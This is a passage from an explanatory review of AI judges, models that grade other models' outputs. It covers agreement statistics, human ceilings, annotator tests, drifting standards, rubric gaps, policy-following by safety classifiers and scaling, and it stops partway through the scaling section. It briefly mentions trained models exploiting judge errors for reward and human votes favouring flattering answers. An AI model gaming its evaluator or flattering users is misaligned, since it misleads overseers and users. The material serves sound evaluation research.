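# Keeping AI judges aligned with human values and preferences as they grow more capable

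## What an AI judge is and how its agreement with people is measured

An AI judge is a model that evaluates another model's output in place of a human rater, by giving a score, a label or a preference between two answers. The model or product whose outputs it evaluates is called the system under test. Researchers adopted AI judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which count the words an output shares with a reference text, are of little use for open-ended answers with no single right wording. AI judges now rank models on benchmarks, flag bad replies in deployed products, and supply the reward from which other models learn. Their errors carry over into whatever they measure or train, so anyone who relies on a judge first needs to know how closely its verdicts match those of people.

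### One comparison from start to finish

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which a user asked about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-3.5 wrote one answer, Vicuna-13B, a small open model, wrote the other, and GPT-4 judged them. GPT-4's prompt contained an instruction, the user's question and the two answers, under the neutral names Assistant A and Assistant B. The instruction was to compare the answers impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, without letting their order or length affect the result. GPT-4 had to give a short explanation and then a verdict in a fixed format: A, B, or C for a tie. The fixed format lets a program collect the verdict without a human reading the explanation.

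When GPT-3.5's answer was shown first, GPT-4 chose it, describing it as more detailed and better organized. The researchers then swapped the two answers and ran the prompt again, and GPT-4 chose Vicuna's answer as the more detailed one. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only one of them.

Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by asking the judge twice, once with the answers in each order, and recording a win only when the same answer won both times. The etiquette question therefore counts as a tie. Each system's win rate over many questions determines its ranking.

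### Forms and uses

Pairwise comparison suits small differences in quality, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, from 15 pairs for six systems to 435 for thirty. A judge that gives each answer a single score avoids that growth. However, a score of 7 has no fixed meaning, and Zheng and colleagues expected such scores to change more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model changed. Including a reference answer in the prompt can help with either method. On ten mathematics questions, each judged with the two answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution.

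A rubric-based judge works from written criteria. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), judges scored answers from 0 to 100 on five criteria, with a description for each band of twenty points. A rubric can also be much narrower. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behavior in AI systems, the judge gives a yes or no on whether a reply commits one particular violation. A reward model is a judge trained on human preferences, and developers use its score as the reward when they train another model. It usually gives a number with no explanation.

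Different errors matter in each of the three uses (comparing systems, monitoring products, supplying training reward). A ranking averages over hundreds of verdicts, so random mistakes tend to cancel out. A monitor that blocks replies acts on each verdict separately, so mistakes don't cancel out. In training, the model being trained learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly, including replies that the judge scores highly by mistake.

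### Counting agreement

The simplest measure is accuracy against human labels, which is the share of items where the judge's verdict matches the human one. Suppose people and a judge each choose between answers A and B on 200 pairs. People prefer A in 120 pairs and the judge prefers A in 130. They make the same choice in 160 pairs, so the judge's accuracy is 80%.

| | Judge prefers A | Judge prefers B | Total |
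|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer A | 105 | 15 | 120 |
| People prefer B | 25 | 55 | 80 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

Raw agreement is 160 out of 200, or 80%. Luck alone would produce a good part of that. A judge that picked A for 65% of the pairs without reading them would coincide with people on A in 0.60 × 0.65 = 39% of pairs and on B in 0.40 × 0.35 = 14%, which makes 53%. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that anyone could achieve above chance:

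kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one verdict is far more common than the other. If the people and the judge each preferred A in 180 of the 200 pairs, chance agreement would be 82%, and the same raw agreement of 80% would give a kappa of about −0.11. There would be no pair in which both preferred B. Verdicts are often this uneven in product monitoring, where most replies are acceptable and the judge is used to find the few that are not.

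For scores, researchers often use a rank correlation. Spearman's correlation replaces each score with its rank and measures how closely the two rankings match, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves and measures how close they lie to a straight line. Adding the same amount to every one of the judge's scores changes neither correlation. If people give five answers 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 out of 10 and the judge scores each two points higher, both correlations equal 1, even though none of the judge's scores match the human ones. This is harmless if the scores are only used to rank answers, but a product that blocks every reply the judge scores below 5 would let through the answer that people rated 4, because the judge gave it a 6.

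The same set of labels can therefore show strong or mediocre agreement depending on the measure. In *Ask or Answer* (2026), a study of conversations about health misinformation, a judge's score matched the average of three doctoral students' scores, after rounding, on 73% of 100 samples. Their rank correlation was 0.72, but Scott's pi, a chance-corrected measure close to kappa, was 0.55. Comparing averages is even riskier, because they can nearly match when individual scores differ. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a policy chatbot for students with GPT-5.4 as the judge. On whether replies were based on the retrieved documents, the judge's average was 1.67 out of 2 and the human average was 1.63, but kappa on the individual replies was 0.40. For correctness, kappa was 0.14, and the judge was also more generous than the raters.

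An AI judge can be usable for ranking models, which requires only average scores, even if it is a poor guide to any one reply. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared a group of judges with human raters on 300 samples of model behavior. On single samples, the correlation between the judges' scores and the human raters' scores ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. It rose substantially when the researchers averaged the scores for each model.

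### The human ceiling

Whether a kappa of 0.57 is good depends on the task. People also disagree with one another, partly from carelessness and partly because they want different things. The usual standard for a judge is the level of agreement among people, called the human ceiling.

The best-known comparison of this kind, from 2023, used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers by six models. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of votes, and people agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The summary that a strong judge reaches over 80% agreement, about the human level, is based on the figures without ties.

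Two features of the study inflate that number. Leaving out ties removed more than a third of the votes between GPT-4 and people, and those were probably the close calls. The six models also ranged widely in ability, from LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant, to GPT-4 itself. Agreement between the judge and people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap between two models widened. The 85% is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge can compare two strong systems of similar quality, a task that is harder and now more common.

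Recent papers often report the judge's agreement with people alongside the ceiling, which is people's agreement with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge agreed with raters at a kappa of 0.71, and the raters agreed with each other at 0.76. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) found kappas of 0.77 to 0.84 between its judges and the combined labels of five experts. On each of three criteria, the judges' agreement was within the range found between pairs of experts. In *Ask or Answer*, the judge's agreement was 0.55, below the 0.63 to 0.78 among the human evaluators, although the paper still calls the judge a reliable proxy.

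A judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, so it is misleading to call agreement between humans a "ceiling". Suppose each rater independently picks the better of two answers 90% of the time. Two raters then agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs, while a judge that never erred would agree with each of them on 90%. A judge exactly as error-prone as a person would agree with the majority vote of three raters about 88% of the time, because the vote cancels some individual mistakes. Comparing that 88% with the 82% between individuals makes the judge look better than people when it is only as accurate as they are.

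The remedy is to compare a human rater with the same majority vote. A fourth rater compared this way would also score 88%. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) applies this idea to published judge evaluations. It leaves out one rater at a time, compares that rater with the median score of the others, and uses the result as the benchmark for how well the judge matches the pooled label. The paper also makes the comparison separately for items on which raters agree strongly, partly or hardly at all, since an overall figure can hide the results on contested items.

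### When a judge may replace a rater

Even a fair comparison doesn't show how large a shortfall is acceptable or how much of the difference is due to chance. No general threshold for accuracy or kappa settles this, because a good value on one task can be poor on another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) tests the judge directly against each human rater instead of using such a threshold.

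1. At least three people label the same outputs, usually 50 to 100 of them, and the judge labels them too.
2. The researcher sets one rater aside and checks, for each output, how many of the other raters the judge agrees with and how many the absent rater agrees with. For numerical scores, distance from the others' scores takes the place of this count.
3. The researcher works out two shares: the outputs on which the judge does at least as well as the absent rater, and the outputs on which the absent rater does at least as well as the judge. A draw counts towards both.
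4. The judge receives a head start, written ε, because its labels cost so much less. The suggested values are 0.2 against experts, 0.15 against skilled raters and 0.1 against crowd workers. A paired t-test then checks whether the judge's share exceeds the rater's share minus ε by more than chance would explain.
5. The researcher repeats this for every rater and applies a correction for running several related tests, which keeps the expected proportion of false wins among the judge's wins to 5%.
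6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Suppose that on 100 outputs the judge does better than an absent expert on 15, worse on 20, and equally well on 65. The judge then does at least as well as the expert on 80% of outputs, and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 85%. If the judge gets a head start (ε) of 0.2, it has to beat 65%, which it does comfortably (t ≈ −2.5). With a head start of 0.1 it has to beat 75%, and the margin is too small to rule out luck (t ≈ −0.8). A pass therefore means that the judge is good enough given what it saves, not that it is better than the person. The choice of ε can also decide the result. Calderon and colleagues found that almost every judge passed almost everywhere with ε above 0.3, and almost none did with ε below 0.05.

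They ran the test with six models on ten datasets, and on nine of these at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, where GPT-4o matched the majority label in 68% of cases but, in the main run on the full data, beat none of the three experts, even with the largest head start. This is in some tension with the 2023 result but does not refute it, because an adequate judge can fail when there is so little data. The MT-Bench sample had only about two labels per item, so the "other raters" were often a single person.

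The original test requires the same people to label every item, which crowdsourced data rarely satisfies. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. Their version draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and checks whether the three labels still agree about as well as before. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items, and by default allows disagreement to grow by at most 10%. They tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35%. The figure rises to 47% under a more lenient count, which includes a pass with any of up to five kinds of prompt. The task mattered more than the model, with every judge passing on the sentiment of restaurant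 reviews and none on persuasiveness.

A pass also means little when the people themselves barely agree. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure for several raters. They advise against relying on the test when agreement is below 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fall below that threshold, and AI judges are mainly used to compare such outputs. The test also cannot detect a mistake that the judge shares with the human raters, because their answers are its only reference.

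### Consistent judges and valid ones

Running a judge twice on the same answer is easy and needs no human labels, but it reveals only random error, so a repeatable score can still be wrong. Tiwari measured repeatability and agreement with people separately. Nine people and two small open judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 answers from a very weak model, and each judge scored every answer three times. LLaMA gave exactly the same score all three times for 97% of the answers, and Qwen did for 92%, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.28 and 0.34. Disagreement among the human raters doesn't explain this, since their scores correlated at 0.97 with one another. LLaMA also scored the answers 23 points too high on average. Stronger judges may well do better than these two, but repetition would not reveal a consistent bias in them either.

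Agreement among several judges has the same limitation. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models score 150 items. The students formed a highly reliable panel and so did the models, but the two panels agreed less with each other than either did internally. Agreement between the panels was highest on a 0 to 5 scale and lowest on a 0 to 10 scale. The scale is in effect part of the judge, so changing it after validation leaves the judge unvalidated.

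Even when an AI judge's agreement with people is real, the two may have trouble with different cases. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, using a method from educational testing. They took 1,600 news summaries that people had rated for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance, and had 17 open models rate them as well. For each group, they fitted a statistical model that predicts a rating from the quality of the summary, the strictness of the rater, the difficulty of scoring well on that criterion, and the steps of the scale. The average distance between actual and predicted ratings shows where a group's ratings remain erratic after accounting for these factors.

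Judges and people correlated at 0.37 on the quality of the summaries, but at only 0.09 on which cases were hard to rate. With only the larger judges and expert raters, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while the one for difficulty stayed at 0.09. Some of this gap is probably noise, because averaging three experts' deviations gives only a rough measure of difficulty. But noise does not explain the pattern across criteria. If a case counts as hard when its difficulty is above the group's own midpoint, 75% of the consistency ratings were hard for the judges and 51% for people, compared with 35% and 57% for coherence. None of the judges had more than 14 billion parameters, so the finding may not carry over to the strongest models. Where it does hold, sending the cases that people find difficult to human review would miss many of the cases the judge handles worst, particularly on whether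 a summary is faithful to its source.

### What can move after validation

Every figure so far describes one judge, on one collection of outputs, against one set of human labels. To repeat the measurement later, evaluators keep an anchor set, a fixed set of outputs with frozen human labels, and have the judge score it again at each check. Between checks, the judge, the outputs or the human standard can change. The judge can change because its provider updates the model or someone edits the prompt or the scale. If it then scores the same outputs differently relative to the fixed labels, that is judge drift, which the anchor set is designed to catch. The outputs can change, for example when a new version of the system under test makes kinds of mistakes that the anchor set does not contain. The human standard can also change, which is called standard drift, when raters or the people who write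 their rules come to count different things as good. A judge can then still match the frozen labels perfectly even though people no longer agree with them.

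## Which human standard a judge should follow, and how that standard changes

Before people can check a judge, they have to decide what it should agree with. This human standard has three common forms. People can vote for the answer they like better. They can label answers under an annotation policy, a set of instructions on what to look for and how to use the rating scale. They can also write general rules for a model's behavior, as AI companies do in a constitution or model specification, and have the judge apply them.

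These forms can conflict. Suppose someone shares a business plan with a serious flaw, and one reply praises the plan while another explains the flaw. The person may vote for the praise, while a rater working under a policy on accuracy would choose the criticism. Either verdict from the judge would then be wrong by one of those standards. Under a specification that asks for both warmth and honesty, the judge has to weigh one against the other.

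### Votes, and what people value on reflection

A vote needs no instructions, and it can reflect qualities that the voter couldn't put into words. But it doesn't record the voter's reason, and pooling votes into a majority hides stable differences between people by treating them as noise. *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) had 32 trained annotators choose between pairs of answers or mark them "neutral". Four models then predicted each person's choices. Examples of that person's earlier choices, some with their spoken reasons, raised accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points over a judge that had no information about the person. Among the ten people who judged both helpfulness and harmlessness, a habit of choosing "neutral" carried over between the two tasks (a correlation of 0.73).

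On reflection, people also don't always value the reply they voted for. Someone who chose the flattering reply about the business plan may later wish they had taken the warning. If voters generally favor replies that agree with them, a judge that matches their votes will too.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for this tendency in three collections of human choices. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. In Chatbot Arena, users of a public website voted on answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries chose among four answers. An AI grader placed each answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it, and the researchers compared the preferred answers with the rejected ones.

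| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference (more − less) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Preferred answers are modestly more agreeable on average, and agreement is often the right response. When the user made a valid factual claim, the difference was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The preference is troubling when the user is wrong. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters still favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. HH-RLHF annotators favored it by 3.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators favored the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points.

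The contrast between datasets suggests that votes depend heavily on who votes and what the organizers ask. Someone voting on a reply to their own question has a stake in being right, while a paid annotator usually doesn't. But the datasets also differ in their questions and answers, so the study can't isolate the effect of the voter's role.

The grader seems adequate for this purpose. It matched the majority label of three human raters on 92% of 299 examples, and two other graders gave differences in the same direction. But nobody asked the voters to reconsider, so the study does not measure what they value on reflection. The more agreeable answers may also have won for other reasons, such as being clearer. The data do show that votes sometimes reward agreement where the user needed a correction. Measuring the rest of the gap between votes and what voters value on reflection would require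 giving them the relevant facts and asking them to choose again.

### When several labels are reasonable

An annotation policy can address some of these problems, for example by telling raters to ignore flattery or check each claim. But it usually requires one label per item, even when a careful rater would accept more than one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues study this problem, known as rating indeterminacy, in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025). They distinguish a forced choice, in which the rater picks one option, from a response set, in which the rater marks every reasonable option.

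Suppose ten raters label two comments as toxic or not toxic. Some raters would accept either label for the first comment, but they all pick "not toxic" when they have to choose one.

| | Accept only "toxic" | Accept either | Accept only "not toxic" | Forced vote (toxic to not toxic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 to 8 |
| Comment 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 2 to 8 |

The forced votes are identical, but six raters would accept "toxic" for the first comment and only two would for the second. A website that hides comments that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic should hide the first and keep the second. An evaluator who compares judges with the majority vote would mark a judge that does this wrong on the first comment. A judge that calls both comments "not toxic" would get a perfect score, although it would let through a comment that the website wants to hide.

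Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot reveal response sets, the sets of labels that raters consider reasonable, when there are more possible response sets than options. This is true even if raters never make mistakes and we collect more votes. The problem is worst when people and the judge resolve doubtful cases in opposite directions, because they can then give different labels while agreeing completely about which labels are reasonable.

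The researchers tested five judges, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Small, on a public dataset of online comments with human toxicity ratings. Raters had to choose a single answer, so the dataset doesn't show which other answers they would have accepted. The researchers therefore assumed various values for how often a rater who chose "not toxic or hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". They then measured how often each judge's ratings led to the same decision about hiding a comment as the human response sets did.

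With an assumed share of zero, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same decision as people on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. With a share of 0.3, Claude matched people on 55% and Mistral Small on 84%. Claude agreed with the majority vote more often in both cases, because the forced choices had not changed. At a share of 0.4, Mistral Small matched the human decisions on every comment. The best judge for this task therefore depended on a share that nobody had measured. Mistral Small's extreme swings would fit a judge that marks nearly everything as toxic, so they don't show that it understood the comments better.

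Evaluators can measure how often an item has more than one reasonable label by letting raters mark every reasonable label, or by adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions on when to use it. More raters per item also help. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item on a task with a "maybe" option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on a task without one. If only forced choices are available, they recommend comparing the judge's distribution of answers with the human distribution instead of comparing majority labels.

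### Criteria that change during grading

Raters also revise their criteria as they work, which is called criteria drift. Suppose someone grading a customer service chatbot at first passes every reply that answers the question. After thirty replies, they notice that several contain invented refund deadlines, and they begin to fail any reply that gives a deadline without a source. Unless they regrade the first thirty, their labels will follow two different rules.

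He and colleagues, citing Shankar and colleagues (2024), mention changing criteria as one reason researchers doubt that AI evaluations are reproducible. But the criteria often change for the better. The rater could not easily have written the rule about deadlines before seeing the invented ones. A judge whose prompt contains the final rule will then disagree with some of the early labels, and the evaluator may wrongly count those disagreements as the judge's errors.

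A simple precaution is to grade a first batch, settle the criteria, and then grade that batch again. Regrading some early items in later batches shows whether the criteria are still changing. Criteria drift happens while people are labeling a set of items, whereas standard drift can begin after they have finished.

### What written criteria leave out

Writing down criteria makes a standard easier to inspect and change, but some of what people prefer may be hard to write down. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including coding, mathematics, journalism, fiction and academic research, along with records of how people had received them, such as upvotes, prizes, citations and editors' decisions.

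They compared three ways of predicting which texts people had favored:

1. The verifiable part is what computer programs can check, such as whether code passes its tests.
2. The articulable part adds criteria in words, such as "no stumbles read aloud", which an AI judge scores.
3. The full model adds the text itself. It is a language model that the researchers trained on the texts and their outcomes, so it can pick up patterns that none of the criteria describe.

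The measure was AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen favored text above a randomly chosen one that was not favored. Guessing gives 0.5. For upvotes on short stories on Reddit, the criteria reached 0.665 and the full model reached 0.792. The criteria captured 0.165 of the 0.292 that the full model gained over guessing, or 57%. The remaining 43% is the articulability gap, the paper's estimate of how much of the preference is tacit.

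In coding, mathematics, journalism and law, written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference overall. In humor, fiction and peer review they captured 61% to 85%. Individual tasks varied more than these averages, with gaps of up to 28% in coding and 26% in mathematics. Programs alone captured between 13% and 80%. They were poor predictors even of which mathematics answers people accepted on a question-and-answer website. Checks of correctness reached an AUC of at most 0.55 there, while written criteria, such as having a brief and clear argument, reached about 0.65.

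To test whether they had missed some criteria, the researchers increased the number for the Reddit stories from 8 to 144, which raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665. From the rate at which new criteria were still turning up, they estimated a limit of 0.668. The full model may also have learned things unrelated to quality, such as the time of posting. Removing the influence of such features lowered its AUC towards 0.73, still well above the limit for written criteria.

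The gap affects which texts a judge would choose. When the full model and the criteria picked different academic papers as the most cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often. On stories written by AI models, the criteria favored rising tension, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favored rhythm, subtext and voice. Those stories had no human votes, so this comparison shows only that the two would reward different writing.

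Before relying on a rubric, it is therefore worth comparing how well it predicts new human choices with how well a model trained on human choices does. If the model does no better, the rubric is probably sufficient. If the model does much better, the rubric is missing something that people respond to, and adding more criteria may not help. Spangher and colleagues suggest keeping people involved in tasks where this happens.

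However, a large gap is not always a reason to abandon the rubric. Upvotes and citations partly measure popularity, and a model trained on votes can learn to favor flattery as well as good rhythm. The researchers also do not claim that the gap consists of tacit knowledge in the philosophical sense. Prediction accuracy cannot determine whether the unwritten part of a preference should influence a judge.

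### Whether a judge follows a new policy

Written rules let people change a judge's standard by editing the prompt, but only if the judge applies the text it is given. A judge that ignored its instructions and relied on tendencies learned in training could still agree well with human labels if the raters' policy resembled those tendencies.

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which classified user requests as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Removing the policy from the prompt changed their accuracy by no more than about 0.02. The researchers then tried two altered policies. One made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. The other made any mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, even a request for self-harm resources.

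On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. Most of the judges correctly applied an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, so they didn't simply fail to understand instructions. However, Claude models and the small model Tiny Aya got between 15% and 45% of cases wrong when that policy required them to call truly dangerous requests safe.

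The researchers then kept the altered policies but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", and removed all mention of safety. This more than doubled the share of required changes that the judges made. Safety training probably gives the judges such a strong association between certain topics and the word "unsafe" that a few sentences in a prompt don't override it.

Neutral labels are therefore an easy fix to try when an organization's policy differs from the usual one, although the judges still did not fully comply. The fix is also risky, because a judge that follows any policy in its prompt will follow a mistaken or malicious one too. Steerability had no consistent relation to accuracy on the ordinary policy, so a high score on a standard safety benchmark is little help in choosing a judge for an unusual policy. A better test uses cases on which the old and new policies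 require different verdicts. Newer models may do better on such cases than these 13 did.

### One rule alone and the same rule among many

Even when the rules stay the same, a judge can interpret a rule differently depending on how many other rules are in its prompt. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The reply called it generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when its prompt contained only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when the prompt contained 57 rules, including that one.

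The researchers call this multi-rule inconsistency. They score each verdict as 1 for a violation, ½ for unsure and 0 for no violation, and compare the verdict on the whole ruleset with the highest score from separate checks of each rule:

inconsistent if: verdict on the whole ruleset ≠ highest verdict on any single rule

Six judges evaluated 500 conversations using a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec. With two rules, roughly 10% to 30% of the verdicts were inconsistent, compared with 40% to 80% with all 57 rules.

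Part of that growth would occur even if the judge read every rule the same way each time. If each separate check had a 1% chance of a false alarm, 57 checks would produce at least one false alarm in about 44% of conversations with no violation (1 − 0.99^57). A verdict on the whole ruleset can therefore be correct even when it is inconsistent with the separate checks, and the study has no human labels to show which verdict was right.

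The comparison of single rules is stronger evidence of a real shift. Depending on the judge, verdicts on 65% to 79% of the rules changed significantly when the rule was checked within the full ruleset instead of separately. Nearly all of these verdicts became more lenient. When the judges had to give a verdict on every rule before the overall one, the overall verdict almost always followed from those verdicts. So the judges combined their verdicts correctly but read the individual rules more leniently.

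Leniency about a rule such as "Be warm" does little harm, and it may even be the right reading when another rule calls for bluntness, just as lawyers interpret one provision in light of others. Leniency is harder to defend in another example from Liao and colleagues, in which a reply urged a user who felt "a bit buzzed" to take the wheel from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B found that the reply violated the rule against encouraging illegal behavior when the prompt contained only that rule. With all 57 rules in the prompt, it described the reply as encouraging safe behavior.

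Compared with a plain prompt, requiring a verdict on each rule reduced inconsistency in three of the judges and increased it in two, so it is not a reliable remedy. Training one judge to match its own separate verdicts lowered its inconsistency rate from 71% to 38% on new conversations. Rewriting the rules also helped. An automated procedure produced two revised rulesets, under which 18% and 21% of the conversations went from inconsistent to consistent, while 4% went from consistent to inconsistent. Both revisions added explicit priorities and exceptions, which suggests that some of the inconsistency comes from rules that leave the judge to guess their order of importance.

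The number of rules in the prompt is part of the judge being validated, as is the rating scale. Human labels collected one rule at a time can't validate a judge that is given all the rules at once.

### Learning a policy from labels

Developers can also adapt a judge with examples of how people applied the policy. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) does this for replies from shopping chatbots. Three people had rated each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. The researchers used soft prompt tuning, which places a short series of trainable vectors, 32 in this case, before the text of the prompt. Training adjusts only these vectors, not the model itself, until the judge's ratings resemble the human ones.

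Training on 9,615 examples improved all four small models' agreement with people on all three qualities. The largest, Qwen 3.5 9B, then agreed with people more closely than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, which had not received this training. The comparison somewhat favors the trained models, because the researchers tried two ways of starting the training and reported whichever did better on the test data. Repeated runs still showed gains in most cases.

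Some of the original disagreement came from misreading the toxicity scale, on which 5 means completely polite and 1 means hate speech. With a short rubric, Llama 3.1 8B's agreement with the human raters was −0.54 on Krippendorff's alpha, and reversing its scores raised that to 0.39. Giving it the full guideline that the raters had used raised it to 0.64. The raters' own instructions are therefore worth trying before any training.

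The study tested adaptation to one fixed policy, so it does not show how many new labels a judge would need after the policy changes. Qwen 3.5 9B did as well when the researchers trained and tested it with the vectors but without the written rubric. If the vectors alone can encode the policy, the judge may keep applying much of the old policy after someone edits the rubric. The researchers also trained the judge on the rounded average of three ratings, so it learned nothing about where the raters had disagreed.

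### The Model Spec revision of October 2026

Written standards can change, as OpenAI's Model Spec did on October 29, 2026. The Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values in situations their instructions don't address. The new version groups its guidance under five values. The foundation is being faithful to what people intend, followed by four others: minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and showing care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version also changes some default behaviors, adds guidance on using context such as earlier conversations, and drops much of the detailed style guidance.

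Some labels made under the old version remain valid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. A label that marks a lie as a violation is probably still valid, but labels about style are more doubtful. Liao and colleagues used a ruleset from the September 2025 version, which includes rules such as "Be concise and conversational" and "Be creative". A reply that broke such a rule in 2025 may be acceptable under the new version.

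Outdated labels can make the better judge look worse. Suppose an anchor set contains 200 labeled replies, and new rules reverse the correct verdict on 15 of them. A judge that follows the new rules perfectly will match only 185 of the original labels (92.5%), while one that still applies the old rules will match all 200. Someone who looks only at agreement with the anchor set would keep the outdated judge and might report that the other had drifted.

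To avoid this, evaluators can record the rule and policy version each label depends on. After a revision, people relabel the items under the changed rules, plus a sample of the others in case the new wording affects them indirectly. The old labels are still useful for checking whether the judge itself has changed, since that check needs a fixed reference, even an outdated one.

The system under test may also lag behind the standard. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, reports that, according to OpenAI, its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. A model can therefore score lower under the new labels without having become worse. Meanwhile, users may keep voting for the same style of answer. A company that wants its judge to follow both the Spec and its users' votes needs a separate set of labels for each, because revising the Spec changes only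 the Spec labels.

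## Whether more capable judges agree better with people

More capable models might be better judges because they misread fewer questions, notice more factual errors and have learned from more text about what people like. If so, agreement with people should rise with each larger or newer model, and developers could fix many judging errors by waiting for the next release.

Early work on reward models gave this idea modest support. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, fitted a formula to how often reward models correctly predicted which of two answers people found more helpful:

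accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the size of the training dataset. If the logarithms are natural, making the model ten times as large adds about 1.6 percentage points, and using ten times as much data adds about 3.5. Spangher and colleagues also found a small improvement when larger judges scored texts on written criteria. Moving from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to one with 70 billion raised the AUC from 0.705 to 0.711 on one task and from 0.757 to 0.772 on another.

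### Larger models and newer releases

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested two ways of upgrading a judge. They tried larger Qwen3 models, from 1.7 billion parameters (1.7B) through 4B and 14B to 32B, and newer MiniMax releases, from M2 through M2.1 and M2.5 to M2.7. They added two judges from other developers, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, for comparison. The table shows how often the judges matched the human labels on four datasets.

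| Dataset | Items | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 pairs designed to mislead the judge | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% (GLM-5.1) |
| PandaLM | 894 pairs of answers on varied topics | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% (MiniMax M2.7) |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 pairs with website users' votes | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% (mimo-v2-pro) |
| Judge's Verdict | 200 technical answers graded on three levels | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% (GLM-5.1) |

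Using a larger Qwen3 model helped a lot on LLMBar, a little on Chatbot Arena and not at all on the other two datasets. Most of the LLMBar gain came from the first increase in model size, to 4B, which reached 61.7%.

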